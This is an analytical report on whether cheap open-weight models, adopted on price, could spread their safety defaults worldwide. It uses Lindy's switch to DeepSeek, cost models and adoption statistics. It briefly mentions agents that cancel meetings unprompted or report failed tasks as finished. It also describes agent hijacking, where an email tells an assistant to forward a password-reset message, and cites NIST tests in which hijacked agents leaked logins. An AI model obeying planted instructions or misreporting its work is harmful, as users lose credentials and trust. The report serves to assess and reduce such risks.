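# How cost-driven adoption of cheap AI models could set global safety defaults

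## What a safety default is and how a cheap model could spread one

Firms that build artificial intelligence into their products seldom train a large model themselves. They rent or download one from a specialised developer, and the bill is now large enough that many look for the cheapest model that does the job. In 2026 that is often a Chinese model that anyone may download. Every model comes with safety defaults, meaning the way it behaves on safety matters when nobody downstream has changed it. These include which requests it refuses, which tricks work on it and which subjects it avoids. If enough firms buy on price and leave the defaults alone, the defaults of a few cheap models could become the normal safety behaviour of AI around the world.

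Lindy, a San Francisco company, sells an assistant that writes emails, manages calendars and prepares meetings. In May and June 2026 it moved most of its traffic from two US models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to DeepSeek v4 Flash, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Škvorc (2026), a Lindy engineer, puts the saving on that traffic at about 90% in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*. Customers can still choose Claude, but those who don't choose a model now mostly get DeepSeek.

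Lindy tested the change carefully. Its engineers replayed real tasks through several candidates, tried the best one on a small share of users, and then watched for weeks to see whether people used the assistant less. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the replayed tasks but put off real users almost at once. These checks measure whether customers notice a worse assistant. Škvorc mentions no test of which requests the new model refuses, or of what it does when a stranger's email contains instructions addressed to it, though Lindy may have run such tests without writing about them. Usage figures could not replace those tests, because customers won't notice that their assistant has become easier to fool until someone tries to fool it. With the switch, Lindy's assistant took on every refusal, omission and weakness of DeepSeek's model, except where Lindy or the company running the model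 had added its own controls.

### How behaviour gets into a model, and who can change it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to turn one text into another. Sellers charge per million tokens of text, and a token is roughly a word fragment. An assistant that reads a whole inbox every morning processes a great many tokens.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the stages in which developers train a model. In the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, including instructions for poisoning someone. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards the outputs that human raters prefer. Refusals come mostly from this stage, as does much of what users think of as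 a model's manner. Developers make different choices in post-training, so two models that write equally good emails can differ widely in what they will help with.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, by its developer or someone else, usually for one kind of work. The resulting model is called a derivative. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built its own model on Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*.

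Harvey could do this because K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, run the model and alter it. Many people call such models open source, but the term is a little loose because most of their developers don't release the training data and code. The developer of a closed model also keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed cloud.

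Large models need costly chips, so many firms that use an open-weight model pay a host to run it for them. Lindy's host is Atlas Cloud. Lindy is the deployer, the firm that puts the model into a product. DeepSeek, Atlas Cloud and Lindy can each affect what a customer's assistant will and won't do, but the customer deals only with Lindy.

### What travels with a download

Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, and others run outside the model. A tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so every copy of the file has it. A filter is a separate program that screens requests on the way in or answers on the way out. Monitoring for misuse requires someone who can see the traffic over time, and banning abusers requires control of their accounts. The developer of a closed model can run all of these safeguards on machines it controls. When Atlas Cloud runs DeepSeek's model, Lindy's requests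 go to Atlas Cloud and bypass any filter on DeepSeek's own servers. Atlas Cloud can build a replacement, but nothing in the download requires it to.

Repairs have the same difficulty. If Anthropic finds a flaw in Claude, it can change the service for every customer at once. DeepSeek can publish a corrected model, but the correction works only for those who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They are from the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which itself releases open-weight models. They add that when a few such models underlie a large share of the world's applications, one unresolved flaw appears in all of them, and they fail together. Holding a copy appeals to a firm because nobody can alter its model without its knowledge, but for the same reason the model's defaults stay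 as they were on the day of the download.

A safeguard that spreads with a model may still not last. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. People can also deliberately remove refusals with a small amount of further training. That is a serious but separate problem, because a safety default matters most for people who leave the model unchanged. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip a model's safeguards.

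### Four kinds of default

The most familiar safety default is refusing dangerous requests. If someone asks Lindy's assistant for a convincing bank email that will get pensioners to type in their passwords, the model either writes it or declines. Testers try such requests both plainly and in disguise, and a disguise that works is called a jailbreak. Refusing harmless requests is also a default, and a deployer is more likely to hear about it because honest customers complain.

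In the next kind, the user is innocent and the danger is in the material the model reads. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email, receives both its user's requests and the contents of the inbox as text, and has to distinguish instructions from material it should only read. An attacker can exploit this by sending an email with an instruction to forward the latest password-reset message to a certain address. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, calls this agent hijacking and tests for it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. Lindy's assistant handles much the same material. In simulations by NIST, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

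A model's honesty on political subjects is harder to check. It may decline to discuss a massacre or a disputed border, or it may answer fluently but leave out awkward facts, which a reader who doesn't already know them won't notice. The default can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a deployer that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

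The last kind of default is how a model acts without supervision, which matters even when there is no attacker or sensitive subject. One of the questions Škvorc wanted a candidate model to pass was "Can it decide when not to send?" An assistant told to resolve a calendar conflict might ask first, or it might cancel the client meeting. It might also report a failed task as finished. As agents take on more work with fewer people checking it, this default matters more than it did when models only answered questions.

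A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the remedies differ too. A host can filter a model's output to block the phishing email, but filtering can't restore the paragraph that a model left out of a history lesson.

### The claim in four links

The argument that price will determine the world's safety defaults requires four things to be true: firms choose models largely on price, the cheap models behave differently on safety from the models they replace, the difference still reaches users after any changes by the host and the deployer, and the outcome is hard to reverse. Someone who gave each a 70% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all four at about one in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). They are probably not independent. Wide use of a model brings tools and habits that make it harder to leave, so if the first is true, the last is somewhat more likely.

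Lindy's switch fits the claim that lower prices drive adoption about as well as a single case can. Škvorc advises other firms to identify work that a cheaper model can do well enough, and to move that work to it. The claim would be wrong if most firms kept paying for expensive models after a much cheaper one had passed their own tests. It would also be wrong if firms were adopting open-weight models for other reasons, such as keeping data on their own servers, and would have done so at any price. The scale of adoption also matters, and as late as August 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) described open-weight models as far from the norm in enterprise AI.

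To affect global safety defaults, cheap models need only have different defaults from their rivals. Stricter defaults would spread just as well, though the worry is about weaker ones. Independent tests would refute this link if they found no consistent gap, or a gap that closed as the cheap developers caught up. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the models are not only cheap but also open-weight, mostly Chinese and usually some months behind the best closed ones, and any of these traits might account for a difference. Anyone trying to improve the models' behaviour needs to know which trait is responsible, even though buyers get the same behaviour whatever the cause.

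A deployer could check whether the difference reaches users by sending the same dangerous requests and planted instructions to the same product before and after a change of model. If the results match, the filters and instructions around the model have made up for the difference, and it does not reach that product's users. There is some evidence that the layers between model and user affect results. Škvorc found that the same model scored differently depending on which host ran it, and guessed that some hosts were running compressed versions. He was measuring quality, but compression or a faulty set-up could affect refusals too. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, reports that some of the refusals it recorded from Kimi K3 came from the provider's filters and not from the model alone. A test result that looks like a model's default may therefore be partly due to the host.

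The last link is lock-in, a state in which users stay with a model because the expense of leaving outweighs the gain. This is easy to confuse with the irreversibility of releasing an open-weight model. As Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall every copy, but firms can still stop using the model. Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, has said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, as The Decoder reported in *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. If most buyers are like him, the market has no lock-in. Leaving would require roughly the same work from Lindy as the first switch did, including new tests, new prompts and some weeks of monitoring, and the company has already shown that it will do this for a large enough saving. If firms moved every few months to whichever model was cheapest, that would refute the link. Weak defaults could still do harm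 before firms switched, for example if a customer's assistant gave away a password.

### What exactly might persist

A single model is the least likely thing to last. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) profiled four leading Chinese model families and warned that the set of most advanced models could change within months. Old copies, with their flaws, remain in products that nobody maintains, but they are unlikely to become the world baseline, meaning the safety behaviour that most systems in use actually show.

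A model family is more likely to last as a default. A family is the line of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. A firm that has fitted its prompts, software and fine-tuning to Qwen has some reason to take the next Qwen. If the firm stays with Qwen, Alibaba decides how the next version behaves, and can post-train it differently from the last. Families can also be displaced. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, before their own models took over.

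The third candidate is a norm, meaning a shared expectation of how much safety work developers do before release and how much of it buyers ask to see. A norm could outlast every model now in use. If developers that skip the work lose no customers, their American, European and Chinese competitors will all find it hard to justify the expense. Firms could then switch models often and still get similar defaults each time, so Crivello's readiness to switch is strong evidence against lock-in to a model but much weaker evidence against a lasting norm.

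It is not clear which way this norm is moving. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that developers' safeguards varied widely and that best practice was not yet established. Later that year, Z.ai, one of the companies whose low prices are the reason for the worry, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, vetted security partners examined the model first, paying users got access next, and the company released the weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. This is more caution than an open-weight developer has to show.

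## Why buyers choose on price and what the price leaves out

A firm looking for the cheapest adequate model must first decide what counts as adequate. Lindy used its existing system as the standard. Its engineers adjusted their instructions to DeepSeek's model until the model's scores on replayed tasks roughly matched those of the existing system. "You do not need God to write your emails," as Škvorc puts it. Once a firm has set its standard, it compares the cost per finished task of the models that meet it and gives the work to the cheapest. It keeps an expensive model for tasks that the cheap ones do badly.

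Firms therefore use price only to choose among models that already meet their standard. A safety property affects the choice only if the firm has included it in that standard. Otherwise, the firm treats a model that ignores instructions planted in an email and a model that obeys them as equally adequate, and buys the cheaper one.

### Price per token and cost per task

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies in November 2026. In *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the Chinese business reporter 岳 (2026) writes that Menlo's report gives an average price per million tokens of $0.13 for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. The open-weight price had fallen by about two-thirds in a year. List prices can differ much more. In August, Fortune (2026) gave $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek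 V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though this compares a small model with a flagship.

The price per token is a poor guide to the total bill, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job and fail at different rates. If a firm repeats a task until it succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The example below uses Menlo's two average prices. The other figures are invented and assume that the cheap model uses more tokens and fails more often.

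| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Tokens per attempt | 3 million | 0.6 million |
| Cost of one attempt | $0.39 | $0.42 |
| Success rate | 60% | 95% |
| Model cost per finished task | $0.65 | $0.44 |
| Staff time on failures, at $1 each | $0.67 | $0.05 |
| Total per finished task | $1.32 | $0.49 |

With equal success rates, the open-weight model would stay cheaper until it used about 5.4 times as many tokens as the closed one.

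NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1, then DeepSeek's best model, while performing at a similar level across 13 tests. The announcement also quoted the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates", so the publisher had an interest in the result.

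Harvey, the legal AI company, got the opposite result on 100 tasks from its own benchmark. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that a fine-tuned Kimi model passed 15% of them for $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14% for $954. Excluding fine-tuning, Kimi cost $5.60 per passed task and Opus cost $68. Both models failed so often that a lawyer would have to check all their work, which could easily cost more than either model.

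### Why agents make the price matter more

A chatbot can answer a question after reading it once. An agent works in steps, and before each step it usually has to read the whole record of its work so far. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, the agent reads 5,000 at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the twentieth. By then it has read 1.05 million tokens in total, although the record is only 100,000 tokens long.

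Sellers charge much less for text that a model has just read, because they can reuse cached intermediate results instead of recomputing them. In *Lindy Teammate*, an interview on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Flo Crivello of Lindy put the company's cache rate at 85%. A fall to 65% would nearly double what the company pays, so an alarm goes off when the rate drops.

Agents also keep working after their users go home, so a firm's bill depends on how much work it hands over rather than how many people are typing. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use hundreds of models. Agent traffic there has grown 37-fold since early February, while traffic from people has grown fivefold. A price difference that hardly mattered for a few hundred chats a day can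 decide whether an agent product makes money. Crivello said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that before Lindy switched, its Anthropic bill was larger than its payroll for more than two dozen employees.

Caching can change which model is cheaper. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US rival in ability and price. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for the same three. At these prices, a task that reads a million tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.81 with DeepSeek and $0.84 with OpenAI if none of the input is cached. If 95% of the input is cached, it costs $0.17 with DeepSeek and $0.20 with OpenAI.

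DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparison model on five of CAISI's seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so these figures leave out the cost of failures. Even so, the largest saving is far smaller than the tenfold savings in the headlines.

### The cheapest model is not always an open-weight one

Closed developers have cut their prices too. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that the average token price businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic fell 48% between late February and October, according to an index by the spending-management company Ramp. Price cuts by both companies contributed to the fall, as did cheap cached tokens.

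Between June and the end of October 2026, closed models replaced open-weight ones as the best buy at many budgets. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), from Village, a company that sells AI market data, estimates each model's cost per task and identifies the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets. In June, open-weight models led at 41% of the budgets, and DeepSeek V4 Flash alone led at nearly a third. By 31 October the open-weight share had fallen to 3%, mainly because OpenAI had released two cheap models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. Using a much wider range of budgets raises the October share to 16%. The estimates use prices from hosted services, but a firm with its own chips may run an open-weight model for less.

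Open-weight models had led before, usually after one strong release, and each time their share fell by about half or more within a quarter. So buying on price does not in itself favour Chinese defaults. A firm that chose DeepSeek on price in June could have switched to OpenAI in October if it recalculated its costs every few months, but otherwise it may still be running DeepSeek.

### Sending each job to a different model

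A firm can use several models through a gateway, software that sends each request to one of them, often choosing by price. Suppose an expensive model costs $1 per task and a cheap one costs 10 cents. If the cheap model can do 800 of every 1,000 tasks, the bill for those 1,000 tasks falls from $1,000 to $280. The cheap model then does 80% of the tasks but makes up only 29% of the new bill. The share of tasks matters more for the spread of safety defaults, and a firm's accounts will understate it.

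Most large companies have at least considered such a router. *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026), a Tokenomics Foundation survey with 472 responses, found that 86% of respondents were using or evaluating one. Crivello advises against routers and prefers to keep one model for simplicity.

Lindy and Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, are the best-known companies to have switched to cheaper models, and both companies' figures need some care. Lindy's Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that DeepSeek's small model was a hundred times cheaper than Claude, or fifty times after allowing for worse caching. Lindy reports that its bill for the traffic it moved fell by about 90%, a factor of ten, which is the better figure to use because it reflects what the company actually paid. Crivello also said that stronger Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, were no longer dramatically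 cheaper than Anthropic's. Lindy has since launched an assistant on DeepSeek that uses more tokens, and sells it at a loss.

Coinbase's switch concerns its own engineers, who can still pick another model. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company was "experimenting with defaulting" to GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, according to Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports that Coinbase halved its AI spending while its token use kept rising. But Coinbase also began routing requests by price and raised its cache rate from 5% to 60%. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they did for GPT-5.4 mini, the higher cache rate alone would cut input costs by about half. The Chinese models surely helped, but nobody outside Coinbase can tell how much of the saving came from them.

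### Why many buyers still pay more

Buyers care about more than price and test scores, or open-weight models would have taken most of the market in 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed models with the same intelligence score. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models took 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the average price.

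Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount bought for each 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is just above one for AI models in the short run, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. If buyers saw models as interchangeable, the figure would be far higher, because a small cut would attract every rival's customers. Lisk (2026), in a student thesis at New York University, estimated 0.78, or 1.10 when assuming a smaller market.

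These estimates probably understate the effect of a large, lasting price gap. They measure how use responds over a short period, but Lindy needed weeks of trials before a lower price changed what it bought. Demand has also shifted quickly since then. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on its gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June.

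Demirer and colleagues suspect that the reluctance comes from differences between models that intelligence scores miss, in a passage that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Lindy found such a difference when Kimi K2.5 did well in the company's tests but then annoyed its users. Testing is also expensive. Crivello spends about $10,000 adapting Lindy's prompts each time a major model comes out, which a firm with a $1,000 monthly bill would never recover. And when a mistake would have serious consequences, saving a few dollars on tokens hardly matters.

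Buyers put performance ahead of price. In Menlo's 2025 survey, 61% cited performance as a reason for changing provider, 36% cited price and 22% cited security and compliance, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. Some buyers spend what they save on a better model. As prices fell during 2025, the typical model in use became markedly more capable, according to a later version of the Demirer study that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

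Many companies, however, expect to rely less on closed models. Of those surveyed by the Tokenomics Foundation, 51% placed themselves near the closed end of a scale from open-weight to closed models, and only 24% expected to be there in a year. But just 4% asked their suppliers for lower prices, while 23% wanted more detailed data on their use and spending. Price seems to decide which model companies choose for routine, high-volume work, where several models are good enough, and to matter much less for difficult work.

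### Governments have other reasons

Price matters to governments too, but they may prefer an open-weight model even if a closed one costs the same. They can run it on their own servers, so tax or health records never leave those servers. They can also keep using it if a foreign supplier withdraws. Anthropic, for example, refuses to sell Claude in China.

Buyers also choose models for how well they handle local languages. AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. All three are free to download, so the price of the model cannot explain the change. A more likely reason is how well the starting model handles the region's languages. The change is evidence that Chinese open-weight models are spreading,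 but only weak evidence that price is the cause. If such cases are common, raising the price of Chinese models or lowering the price of American ones would do little to change which models governments use.

A ministry that downloads a model to avoid dependence on one foreign power may still get political omissions that suit another.

### What the price leaves out

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction. If an assistant writes a convincing bank email for a fraudster, the pensioners who type in their passwords lose money, while the firm that chose the model usually does not.

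Suppose a model with better safeguards would cost a firm an extra $50,000 a year, but would reduce expected losses by $10,000 a year for the firm and $200,000 for strangers. The total savings would exceed the extra cost by $160,000, but the firm itself would be $40,000 worse off. It might also lose honest customers because of the model's strict refusals. The firm could therefore choose the weaker model even if it knew all these figures. Better information would help it avoid harm to itself, but would not make it count harm to others.

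One firm's choice probably causes less harm than this in cases of deliberate fraud. If one assistant refuses to help, a fraudster can download an open-weight model instead, so the firm stops only fraudsters who wouldn't take the trouble. The choice matters more when the user means no harm, such as when a hijacked assistant sends a phishing message to everyone in the user's address book.

A failure like that also hurts the buyer, which is the best reason to think the market will correct some of the problem. NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading US models. Stolen passwords bring angry customers and perhaps lawsuits, so a firm has selfish reasons to avoid such a model.

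How much those reasons matter depends on the saving. Suppose a successful attack would cost a firm $500,000, and the yearly chance of one is 0.5% with the stronger model and 6% with the weaker, the same ratio as in CAISI's tests. The weaker model then adds $27,500 a year in expected losses. A firm that would save $20,000 a year by switching should keep the stronger model, while one that would save $1 million should switch and spend some of the saving on filters. A firm that has never tested for hijacking will not make this calculation.

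A government has more reason than a firm to consider the harm a model causes to other people, because many of the victims are its own citizens and it pays for the police. But the ministry that buys the model may have a separate budget from the police, and then it faces much the same temptation as a firm to ignore that harm.

Knowing about a model's faults may not stop a company from using it. Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that his own product refuses to answer when he asks about Tiananmen, and he wants the United States to ban the Chinese models his company runs on. He objects more to censorship, Chinese influence and unfair competition than to phishing, but he faces the same pressure as any firm whose rivals can buy the cheaper model. "I can't not adopt these models while they're out there," he said. He would accept cleaned-up versions instead of a ban, but sees no private incentive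 to make them. A firm that retrained DeepSeek's model and published the result would pay the whole cost, while its competitors could use the model for free.

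## How widely cheap open-weight models are used

Lindy and Coinbase moved to cheaper models within months, but two companies are weak evidence about the whole market. Published figures for the spread of open-weight or Chinese models range from 4% to 89%. Some count downloads, while others count new models built from existing ones, tokens or money. Some are shares of the whole market, and others are shares of open-weight models only. Most of these figures are sound, but each covers different users and leaves out different uses.

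### Downloads

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing model weights, and it counts each model's downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, Chinese models had 97 million and American models 177 million. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or 82%, so the Chinese lead is mostly due to one company.

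A download here means any request for a model's files, by a person or a program. If a company's automatic tests fetch a small model 50 times a day, they add about 18,000 downloads a year without anyone asking the model a question. A bank that copies a model to its own servers for 20,000 employees may add just one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems. They removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to July 2025, and nearly all of the Chinese lead dates from after that. Automatic traffic inflates American totals too, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

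*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter count, with at most one download per user per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Most of the rest went to unaffiliated users and online communities, many of which repackage other developers' models. This count credits downloads of a repackaged model, such as a copy of Qwen, to the repackager, so both national shares are probably too low. The data also include image models, and they end just after the Chinese total passed the American one in Lambert and Brand's count. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the stricter one doesn't support a large Chinese lead by that date.

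Most downloads from Hugging Face are of small models. The company analysed its whole site in August 2026 and found that models with under a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, while those with over 100 billion accounted for 1% (The AI Wire, *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026). One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into numbers so that software can search them by meaning, and because it doesn't answer users, it has no refusal behaviour to spread.

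Lambert and Brand leave such models out, but about three-quarters of the downloads they count are of models under 10 billion parameters. When they compared large models with others of similar size, the Chinese lead disappeared in several cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the download target the pair set for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell short of theirs. DeepSeek could still have many users, because most firms rent a model of that size from a host, which may need to download it only once.

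Alibaba reports 3 billion Qwen downloads, over three times Lambert and Brand's figure. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that these came in the six months to August 2026. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a China Daily article that China's trade promotion council republished, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its site in 2026.

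Reading the 3 billion downloads as a cumulative total fits the other numbers better. Lambert and Brand's monthly figures imply roughly 670 million Qwen downloads before 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion, which leaves some 300 million for all other sites. If the 3 billion had come in six months, other sites would have had to supply at least 950 million of them.

Alibaba's figure is larger partly because it includes more sites and runs five months longer. A third reason is probably that Hugging Face counted Qwen models that Lambert and Brand exclude, such as those used only for search. For Lambert and Brand's count to have reached Hugging Face's total, Qwen would have needed about 350 million downloads a month from March, more than twice its February figure. Faster growth may explain some of that increase.

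### Derivatives

A derivative starts out with the behaviour of the model it was built from, so it can carry a default to people who have never heard of the original. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model it was built from. Lambert and Brand used these labels to count new derivatives, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and those that only convert a model to another file format. The share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen models alone accounted for 69% that month, and Meta's for 11%.

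Hugging Face's August report counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Developers added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. This steady rate suggests that developers build on Qwen routinely, rather than mainly out of curiosity after each release. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, a figure that may include those hosted on other sites.

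Few derivatives of open-weight models have many users. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of public models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The number of derivatives a model has mostly measures how much developers like to experiment with it. It is a better guide to what they will build on next than to what the public uses now.

The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. A buyer who chooses one because its developer is American may still get some of the behaviour that a Chinese developer trained into the parent model. The national totals don't show this, because downloads of the American derivative count as American.

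The public count also omits derivatives that companies keep private, such as the legal model that Harvey built on Kimi K3. Cursor, an American seller of AI coding tools, has also built on a Chinese open-weight model, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), which cites Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey. One private derivative may have far more users than thousands of public ones combined.

Still, most developers don't make derivatives. In the same survey, only 10% of AI developers did any post-training, up from 6% in 2025. The other 90% may add instructions and filters, but they don't change the weights, so most deployers inherit the original developer's defaults directly.

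### Tokens

Token counts reflect actual use more closely, because a model processes tokens only when it is running. Chinese models processed 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week of 2–8 November 2026, or 55%, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026). Their share was already 48% in the week to 13 September, or 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier, the marketplace handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of its nine most used models was Chinese.

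The gap between China and the United States is less certain than these reports suggest. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week to 22 November, but these figures cover only the nine most used models. The total for all models was again 210 trillion, so the other 80 trillion tokens are not assigned to a country. The Chinese share was therefore at least 53%, and the American share was between 9% and 47%. The 55% figure for early November probably comes from the same kind of tally.

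The most used model on OpenRouter, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed 65 trillion tokens that week, 31% of the total. Any weakness in it would affect nearly a third of OpenRouter's traffic, except where a host or deployer has added protection.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Its figures exclude the developers' own services, the large cloud platforms, companies' private servers and consumer apps. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because it covers a limited selection of users and models and overrepresents models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Cheap models should do unusually well on OpenRouter, because a marketplace is much more useful to a firm comparing prices among hundreds of models than to one that wants only Claude and can buy it from Anthropic.

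The open-weight share is lower on companies' gateways. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models had reached 29% of tokens by June. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to large companies, publishes an index of the traffic through its gateway. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l’essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026) reports that the open-weight share there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. These shares cover only tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts, and exclude tokens that customers send through the gateway to models on other companies' servers. Databricks also earns money from hosting open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are popular.

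The share on Databricks has stopped rising, at least for now. It peaked at about 33% in September and then settled around 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. That fits the earlier finding that closed models had become the best buy at many budgets by October. But four months of data from one company can't separate the effect of the price cuts from that of other changes.

Menlo's estimate, which aims to cover US companies in general, is lower still. Open-weight models had 19% of tokens in September 2026 by this estimate, up from 11% a year earlier. 观察者网 reports that tokens for open-weight models grew 22.5-fold over that year and tokens for closed models 12.1-fold. Those growth rates would raise an 11% share to 18.7%, which is consistent with Menlo's estimate.

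Menlo estimates that open-weight models process about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. If that is 19% of the total, all models together process about 15,000 trillion. OpenRouter was then handling around 540 trillion a month, less than 4% of that total. The two sources cover different groups of users, so OpenRouter's tokens are not simply a subset of Menlo's. But the comparison shows how small OpenRouter's part of the market is, and Menlo's lower open-weight share of 19% is a better guide to what ordinary US companies do.

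### Spending

In Menlo's survey, open-weight models receive only 4% of what US companies spend on models. That may look inconsistent with 19% of tokens, but the two figures agree once the price is included. Take 100 million tokens, divided as in the survey, at Menlo's average prices:

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 19 million | 81 million |
| Price per million | $0.13 | $0.70 |
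| Cost | $2.47 | $56.70 |
| Share of spending | 4.2% | 95.8% |

Open-weight models gained users while their share of spending fell, so that share alone is a misleading measure of their adoption. In 2025, they had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending. Their average price was about $0.43 per million tokens, 3.3 times what it was a year later. Together, the 2025 figures imply a price of roughly $0.83 for closed models. Over the year, use of open-weight models rose 22.5-fold while their price fell by two-thirds, so spending on them grew almost sevenfold. Spending on closed models grew about tenfold.

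Chinese models received 89% of spending on open-weight models. 岳 reports that Moonshot's Kimi received 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11% and Qwen 3%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American family, received 7%. Open-weight models accounted for only 4% of American AI spending, so the Chinese ones received under 4% of the total, not 89% as some headlines claimed. If Chinese open-weight models cost the same per token as other open-weight models, they process about 17% of US companies' tokens.

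Most of the money spent on Chinese models may not reach China. 凤凰网 points out that the model developers are not the ones profiting. Lindy, for instance, pays Atlas Cloud to run DeepSeek's model. Measuring use by spending can also overlook developers whose models companies run on their own machines.

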